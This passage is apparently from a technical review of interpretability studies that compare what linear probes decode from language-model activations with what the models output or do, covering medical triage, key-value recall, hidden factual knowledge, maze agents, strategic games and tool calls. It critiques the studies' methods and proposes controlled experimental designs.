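This gap may not concern anything Qwen worked out, because the AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0. The probe used the average activation over all the tokens, which at that layer is close to a summary of which words the vignette contains. A trained classifier could do well by learning that words such as "overdose" usually accompany hazards. The probe also learned from hundreds of the physicians' labels, while Qwen had only the prompt to indicate what counted as a hazard.

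### What the four interventions tested

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways. One used a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen. The last two added almost the same kind of vector at neighbouring layers, although the researchers call the first of these activation patching.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
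|---|---|---|
| Steerling, 20 hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
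| Qwen, random vector at layer 23, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, the hazard concepts did no better than random ones. But the probes were trained only on Qwen, so this result can't explain why Qwen's output falls short of its probe.

They attribute the SAE's lack of effect to later layers compensating for the edit, but a poor SAE is at least as likely an explanation. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, and about 1,455 features were active on each token. Raising 20 features may therefore have changed very little. The random control changed nothing either, so it doesn't show that the edit could affect any reply. The method also replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, and an imperfect reconstruction would normally alter at least a few replies by itself.

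The vectors at layers 22 and 23 run from the average missed hazard to the average detected hazard. Both groups contain only hazards, so the vectors contrast replies that raise the alarm with replies that don't, rather than hazards with benign cases. This makes a label override likely, as with the contradiction vector in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The published results cover only hazards. If the strongest dose also made the model raise the alarm on many of the 216 benign cases it had passed, the 19 corrections would be little evidence of better judgement.

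The effects at α = 1 may not come from steering. The baseline model sampled its tokens, whereas the steered model always chose the most probable one. That difference alone could explain why all three vectors, including the random one, corrected as many cases as they lost. An unsteered run that always chose the most probable token would show how much the difference contributed. At α = 5, the layer 23 vector had a net gain of 10 cases while a random vector had a net loss of 6, so the layer 23 direction probably affects the replies. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at α = 10.

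### Measuring the gap as information

Information theory offers another way to compare a probe with an output when a question has many possible answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model misreports a value given in its prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and asks for KEY1. The answer is one of about 50 possible words.

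Let V be the correct word, h the activations where the answer is due, and Y the candidate word with the highest logit. The mutual information I(V; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about V. Karim and colleagues call I(V; h) the available information and I(V; Y) the used information, and define routing efficiency as

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; h)

The ratio can't exceed 1 because the model computes Y from h. "Used" here means only that the output reflects V, which corresponds to B, not E.

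A result called Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the used information when only the error rate ε is known. If M words are equally likely, the initial uncertainty about V is log M. After seeing Y, two questions remain. The first is whether Y is wrong, and this uncertainty is at most

b(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

If Y is wrong, the second question is which of the other M − 1 words is right. That uncertainty is at most log(M − 1), and it arises in a share ε of cases. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives

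I(V; Y) ≥ log M − b(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In Qwen2.5-3B, with 256 filler tokens in each gap, the best candidate was right 25.5% of the time, so ε is 0.745:

3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445 nats

Karim and colleagues round this to 0.45. They also trained a linear probe on the final layer. On trials where the model had named the wrong candidate, the probe found the right one 73.9% of the time. The same formula gives

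3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 = 2.322 nats

The researchers warn that this second figure is a proxy, not a bound, because it covers only errors. The formula assumes that all 50 words are equally likely, which may not be true of the trials the model got wrong. If the model failed on only ten of the words, the initial uncertainty on those trials would be log 10, or 2.303 nats, and no probe could provide 2.322 nats.

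Even without this problem, subtracting 0.45 from 2.32 would be a mistake, because 0.45 is the least information the output could carry. A model that always named the next word on the list after the correct one would be wrong every time, but its answers would carry all 3.912 nats of information about the correct word. The formula would give almost zero. A sound comparison needs an estimate of I(V; Y) from the full table of correct words against answers, on the same trials as the probe. Karim and colleagues ran 800 trials, fewer than the table's 2,500 cells.

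With 1,024 filler tokens per gap, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can therefore report the value when it appears nearby, but this intervention changes the prompt, not the representation.

Activation patching comes closer to measuring E. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the attention output at layer 33 from a run with harmless filler restored 18% of the lost preference for the right word. Copying the last MLP block's output moved the preference 20% further from the right word. The late layers influence which word the model outputs, but these patches don't isolate the information the probe detects.

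### Scoring the same answers from inside and outside

*Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), gives a definition that puts the probe and the output on the same scale. For each question, it takes every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and asks how often a scoring method prefers the correct one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

An external scoring method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a significantly higher average K than every external method.

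One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The published example from Gemma-2-9B has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Scoring method | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | External | 3 of 8 |
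| Same, adjusted for answer length | External | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | External | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Internal | 8 of 8 |

Like AUROC, K doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount, so a misplaced threshold like the one in Qwen3-0.6B can't create a gap. Question difficulty can't create one either, because K only compares answers to the same question.

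Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external method. The relative difference was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama-3-8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced that correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

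But the definition compares the probe with every possible external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only three, none of which they trained. They trained the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions, which could explain part of its advantage. Training a classifier on the three external scores with the same questions would test this. The probe is also given each candidate answer, so it measures whether the activations support recognising a correct answer, which may be easier than producing one.

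The probe may also prefer answers that merely sound plausible. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) controls for this with questions whose answers the model never knew. Across eight models, a method for finding the recognised answer among four candidates had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 on known items and 0.28 to 0.40 on unknown ones. Chance was 0.25, so plausibility seems to explain only a small part of the result.

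### Giving the model the probe's training

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, made the probe's and the model's scores closely comparable and added controls that the triage study lacks. They gave eight models technical drawings as text lists of shapes and coordinates, and asked how two shapes were related, for example whether they were parallel or tangent. The probe and the model classified the same 2,000 pairs with the same eight labels. The researchers scored both with macro-F1, the average of the eight labels' F1 scores.

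The probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 and the models 0.028 to 0.344, which left gaps of 0.381 to 0.686. Mistral-7B gave the same label to 99.8% of pairs. Correcting each model's preference for particular labels narrowed the gaps to between 0.345 and 0.562. A misplaced threshold therefore explained part of the gaps, but a much smaller part than in Qwen3-0.6B.

Some of the probes' success had little to do with what the models had learned. Probes on randomly initialized networks scored about 0.48 to 0.55. A set of decision trees given only the raw coordinates scored 0.70, about as well as the probes on the trained models. The prompt already contained the information, and pretraining mainly made it easier to extract with a linear probe.

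Liang and colleagues then gave three of the models supervision like the probe's by fine-tuning each on 400 labelled pairs. The models' scores rose from between 0.089 and 0.141 to between 0.637 and 0.699. Probes trained on the same number of pairs scored 0.611 to 0.627, so the gap disappeared when supervision was equal. The researchers note that fine-tuning may have changed what the models represent as well as how they report it. But the result shows how much a gap can depend on training the probe for a task that the model has to work out from a prompt.

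Steering had little effect in their experiment. At the highest dose, at most 7.0% of answers changed to the target label, compared with up to 8.2% with random steering directions. They measured patching only by whether it restored the probe's prediction, so the patching results don't show whether the models' answers depend on the same activations.

### A design that measures all three

A new version of the triage study could avoid most of these problems. It would start with pairs of vignettes that differ in one clinical detail, such as whether a patient takes a drug that interacts with a new prescription. Each source would supply equal numbers of hazardous and benign cases.

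1. **Matched metrics.** Ask for a one-word verdict, record its logits, and score the probe and the logits with the same measure on the same cases. Fit the cut-off for each on the same training set. Score the free-text replies separately, so that unusual wording doesn't count as a failure to use knowledge.

2. **New sources.** Train the probe on vignettes by one group of authors and test it on another's. This needs far more than the 12 real hazards in the triage study, where the model's sensitivity of 25% had a 95% interval from 7% to 59%.

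3. **Control tasks.** Train the same probe on shuffled labels, on a network with random weights and on word counts. Also remove the part of the prompt that the decision should depend on. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success came from the wording of the conclusions.

4. **Dose and response.** Build a direction from hazards minus benign cases, with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases in each group so that the choice of reply cancels. Add it at doses from a quarter of the natural difference to several times that difference, and count changes on both hazards and benign cases. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, a 2026 paper on learned world models, compares its edits with no edit, random edits and edits towards the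 wrong target. All three comparisons would be useful here. The cosine between two directions is no substitute for this test.

5. **A positive control.** Take pairs in which the model flags the hazard and passes its benign twin. Copy the full activations over the whole vignette from the first into the second, at the layer under test. If the replies don't change, an edit to one direction at that layer can't be expected to change them either.

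The positive control should cover many tokens because a model can spread information across the prompt. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a case in which a probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but editing a single position never transferred the task to a new prompt. The transfer required edits at nearly every position.

| Edit along the hazard direction | Full copy of the activations | Interpretation |
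|---|---|---|
| Changes replies at natural doses | Changes replies | The model uses the signal |
| Changes replies only at large doses | Changes replies | The signal can affect replies but normally contributes little |
| Has no effect | Changes replies | The model uses other information at this layer |
| Has no effect | Has no effect | This layer can't answer the question |

In the first case, the signal's strength on missed hazards would help explain the errors. If the signal was as strong on missed hazards as on detected ones, the fault would lie in a later step or in the threshold, and amplifying the signal would be the wrong fix. For decisions made over many steps, the output score could be the model's payoff, compared with what it could have earned by acting on the decoded belief, as in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026).

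## Do agents act on the beliefs that can be read from their activations?

An agent makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. It may make a bad move because it misjudges the state of the world, or it may judge the state correctly and still choose badly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can fail to reach its goal even when its moves make sense given its mistaken picture of the surroundings. They therefore decoded the model's picture of its surroundings from the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and judged its moves against that picture.

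In this literature, a belief is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world, usually decoded by a probe. The best action depends on both the belief and how much each outcome is worth. The studies differ mainly in where they get the outcomes' values.

### A maze with a key and a locked door

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b in a text maze. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt shows the whole 9-by-9 grid and states whether the agent has the key, but leaves out earlier moves. The model writes out its reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions, and for each one they also made the model choose a move before it had done any reasoning.

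They computed the gap in three steps:

1. Probes read the agent's position, the key and the door from the last three tokens before the move. Together they give a probability q(s) for each of the 142 possible states s.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, gives each state a value g. The researchers fitted g so that the moves the model actually chose tended to lead to states of higher value.
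3. The expected value of a move a is the average value of the state it leads to, weighted by the belief.

In symbols, with next(s, a) for the state that follows,

Q(a) = Σ q(s) · g(next(s, a))

R = (highest Q of any move) − Q(chosen move)

The belief-action gap, R, is the difference in expected value between the best move given the decoded belief and the move the agent chose. A second quantity, I, is how much more than that best move the agent could expect if it learned the true state before choosing. In a constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. The best move is up, with an expected value of 3.95, and choosing after learning the state would give 5.34. So R is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, and I is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

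| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy (spread) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded, new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step, new states | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit the decoded belief better, even though the belief is much vaguer. This is possible because R measures whether a move is good given the belief, not whether the belief is precise. The model has usually chosen a move well before its reasoning ends, so its last tokens may no longer need to encode its exact position.

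But a vaguer belief can also lower R by itself. Suppose that moving up is worth 4 in one state and 0 in another, that moving right is worth 0 in the first state and 4 in the second, and that the agent moves right. If the belief is certain of the first state, R is 4 and I is 0. If the belief is split evenly, both moves have an expected value of 2, so R is 0 and I is 2, although the agent made the same move. Something like this may have happened in the maze. On states the probes had not seen in training, R fell by 0.117 but I rose by 0.088, so their sum fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

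The inferred values are another weak point. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. If g describes the model's preferences badly, the model's moves will look inconsistent with its beliefs even when they aren't. Scoring random moves with the same beliefs and values would show how much of the fall in R is unrelated to the model's choices, but Okcu and colleagues don't report this control.

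### Blocked ways and changes of mind

In three decisions, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked about the same grid. Walking into a wall gains nothing, so these cases don't depend on inferred values. However, the question came in a separate run, and the model may have worked out the answer only because it was asked. On 15 other states, the model's answers about neighbouring walls were always right, while probes on the activations from the original decision were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

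The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. The preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did the correctness of any of the model's six answers about the walls, the key and the door change. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

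The model's activations can be used to predict how strongly it favours one move. A nonlinear readout of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far predicted this strength with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. But when researchers steered those tokens along a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector.

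Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the signal is causally irrelevant. They edited only certain layers and directions, and had no positive control, such as a steering direction known to work in this model. They also tried to change which move the model chose, whereas the readout predicts how firm the choice is. A matching test would steer firmness and measure whether the probabilities of the four moves become more even.

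The site may also have limited influence. Even at the best layer, replacing the full activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases. The visible text had much more influence. When the researchers added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Editing the 12 tokens' activations leaves the earlier reasoning in the context, where the model can still read its preferred move.

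### Measuring the gap in payoffs

Researchers don't have to infer a model's goals in games with stated payoffs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b repeatedly played a game with two actions, A and B, against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play. A linear probe decoded the opponent's probability of playing A from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers worked out the best response to that decoded belief and compared its payoff with the payoff from the model's own play.

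For example, suppose the agent's payoffs are

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 6 | 2 |
| Agent plays B | 3 | 8 |

The opponent really plays A 75% of the time, and the probe decodes 80%. Under the decoded belief, A is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 and B is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0, so the best response is A. Against the real opponent, A earns 5.0 per round and B earns 4.25. A model that plays A 60% of the time earns

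0.6 × 5.0 + 0.4 × 4.25 = 4.7

The gap is therefore 0.3 points per round. The probe's small error costs nothing, because it doesn't change which action is best.

In the experiment, responding to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. This measurement doesn't require editing the activations, so none of the doubts about steering apply.

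But a model can miss payoff for reasons other than ignoring its belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew payoffs at random, so one action is better in this way in half of all games. They also drew the opponents' probabilities uniformly at random. A player that ignored the opponent and always took the action with the higher average payoff would choose correctly in about 86% of these games. It would close about 87% of the gap between random and perfect play, compared with 34.4% for Llama.

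Most of Llama's shortfall therefore comes from comparing the payoffs or choosing between the two letters. The researchers found direct evidence of a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. It still favored A when the researchers listed B first.

A fairer measure of the belief's contribution would subtract what a player would earn by assuming that the opponent plays A half the time. In the example, that assumption gives A an expected payoff of 4 and B an expected payoff of 5.5, so the player picks B and earns 4.25. A player who acts on the decoded belief earns 5.0, which is 0.75 points more. Researchers could then measure how much of this extra payoff the model obtains across many games.

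In the paper's causal test, steering along the probe's weights moved the models' play closer to how they would play against the imagined opponent in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a poker game, the same method had no effect beyond chance in gpt-oss-20b. Probe weights often make poor steering vectors, so these figures may understate how much the belief affects play.

The activations of GPT-5.4 mini are not public, so the belief used here is the one the model stated when asked. Acting on that belief would have improved its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. So a stronger model can have almost no gap between belief and action in a simple game but a clear one in a slightly larger game.

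### Needing a tool and calling it

Agents that can call tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, have to decide when to use them. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a model as needing a tool for a question if that model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. They gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Depending on the model, it either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 problems it could reliably solve alone, and failed to call it for 140 that it couldn't.

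The researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. Both usually worked on arithmetic, but need was harder to decode on factual questions. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

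Cheng and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why the models fail to call a tool when they need one, but it may only restate the failure. Across Qwen3-8B's arithmetic problems, needing a tool and calling one had a correlation of just 0.22, and two probes trained on weakly related labels will tend to find different directions. Two directions can also be nearly perpendicular at one layer and still affect each other through later layers, as the experiments on unfamiliar names showed.

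The more direct evidence comes from steering, but only along the direction for calling a tool. This corrected 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on factual questions, so that direction strongly affects the action. The researchers did not steer along the direction for need. They describe the need probe as correlational and argue that steering along its direction would be meaningless because no output shows what the model internally recognises. But the tool call is itself an output that should change. If strengthening the signal for need made calls more frequent, in proportion to its natural variation, that would be good evidence that the model uses it.

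They also forced or blocked the tool call according to the need probe's output. The table compares this with a rule that never calls a tool. That rule's error rate is the share of all questions on which the model needed a tool.

| Model and task | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% wrong | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
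| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Most of Qwen's improvement on arithmetic could come from calling the calculator less often, without judging individual problems. In Llama, the probe clearly distinguished problems that needed a tool from those that didn't, but it might do so from the form of the problem, since 867 × 671 looks harder than 21 + 59. A probe trained on the model's past failures can learn which forms are hard even if the model never assesses its own ability.

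### What reasoning changes

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 1,076 tasks, using only their behaviour. In one setting, a model had to name the tools a task needed without solving it. In the other, it solved the task and could call any tools. The table shows how often three models, each available with and without written reasoning, named the right tools but used the wrong ones.

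| Model | Tools needed for everything | Tools needed for some steps | No tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 43.9% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4.3% | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 8.4% | 12.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 6.8% | 12.2% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 10.3% | 0.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6.1% | 13.4% | 42.0% |

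When every step requires a tool, reasoning narrows the gap. Li and colleagues also subtract the cases in which a model names the wrong tools but uses the right ones. By that measure, reasoning reduced the gap in Qwen3-235B from 42.6 points to 2.0. Reasoning does not guarantee a small gap, however, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, still had one of 44.5 points.

In the other two columns, reasoning often widens the gap, but this doesn't always mean the model got worse. A model can act against a correct judgement only if it has made one, so better judgement can widen the gap. On mixed tasks, Claude got both the naming and the use of tools wrong 92.1% of the time without reasoning and 50.0% with it. On tasks that needed no tool, however, Claude's judgement improved while its behaviour got worse, as it correctly used no tools in 20.6% of tasks without reasoning and 11.1% with it. The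 unnecessary calls did little harm to its answers, since it still solved 96.2% of these tasks with reasoning.

Reasoning may narrow the gap because it turns a belief into text that becomes part of the model's input. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had models answer "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary before solving each problem. Qwen3-8B then acted against its answer on only 2.1% of arithmetic problems, even though its answers poorly predicted whether it actually needed a tool. Asking the question also changed its behaviour on 49.3% of these problems.

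### An unused belief or a different representation?

A gap between belief and action can remain even when a model responds to its beliefs. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier. In their written explanations for each order, the models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. The researchers scored the costs so that 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 matches a program that updates its beliefs exactly from the same observations. The program was also given the true probabilities behind the simulation, which the models didn't have. The models' scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the simple rule.

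Those two models ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. They acted on their diagnoses but sometimes paid more for protection than it was worth. Poor planning can therefore lower a model's payoff even when the model acts on a correct belief.

A probe may also find information that plays no part in the model's decision. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* argues that this would still be a belief-action gap, because the accurate estimate is present where the model chooses its action, in a form that any later layer could read, and the model earns less than it could. This is an accurate description of wasted information, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix. Strengthening the decoded estimate will do nothing if the action depends on a different, less accurate one, and it is unnecessary if the model already uses the decoded estimate but compares the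 payoffs badly.

The paper also compared its probe with a linear predictor that saw only the payoffs and past moves. The predictor estimated the opponent's probability of playing A almost as well as the probe did, because a simple count of past moves gives a good estimate. The probe might therefore be adding up moves that the model stores separately and never totals itself. For quantities that take more calculation, such as the strategies at which neither player gains by switching, the probe did better than chance and the linear predictor did not, so the model itself has done at least part of the calculation.

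A test based on the example game could separate these explanations. With those payoffs, A is the better action only if the opponent plays A more than two-thirds of the time. If a model uses the decoded belief, lowering it from 80% to 50% should make the model switch from A to B, while lowering it to 70% should not. With the payoffs of the agent's two actions swapped, lowering the belief from 80% to 50% should instead make the model switch from B to A. In a game where A is better whatever the opponent does, the edit to 50% should not change the model's choice. A vector that only promotes the letter B could pass the first check but would fail the last two.

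The test requires a model whose choices change when the history in the prompt shows a different opponent. If a model plays the same way against every opponent, there is no difference in its choices for the decoded belief to explain.
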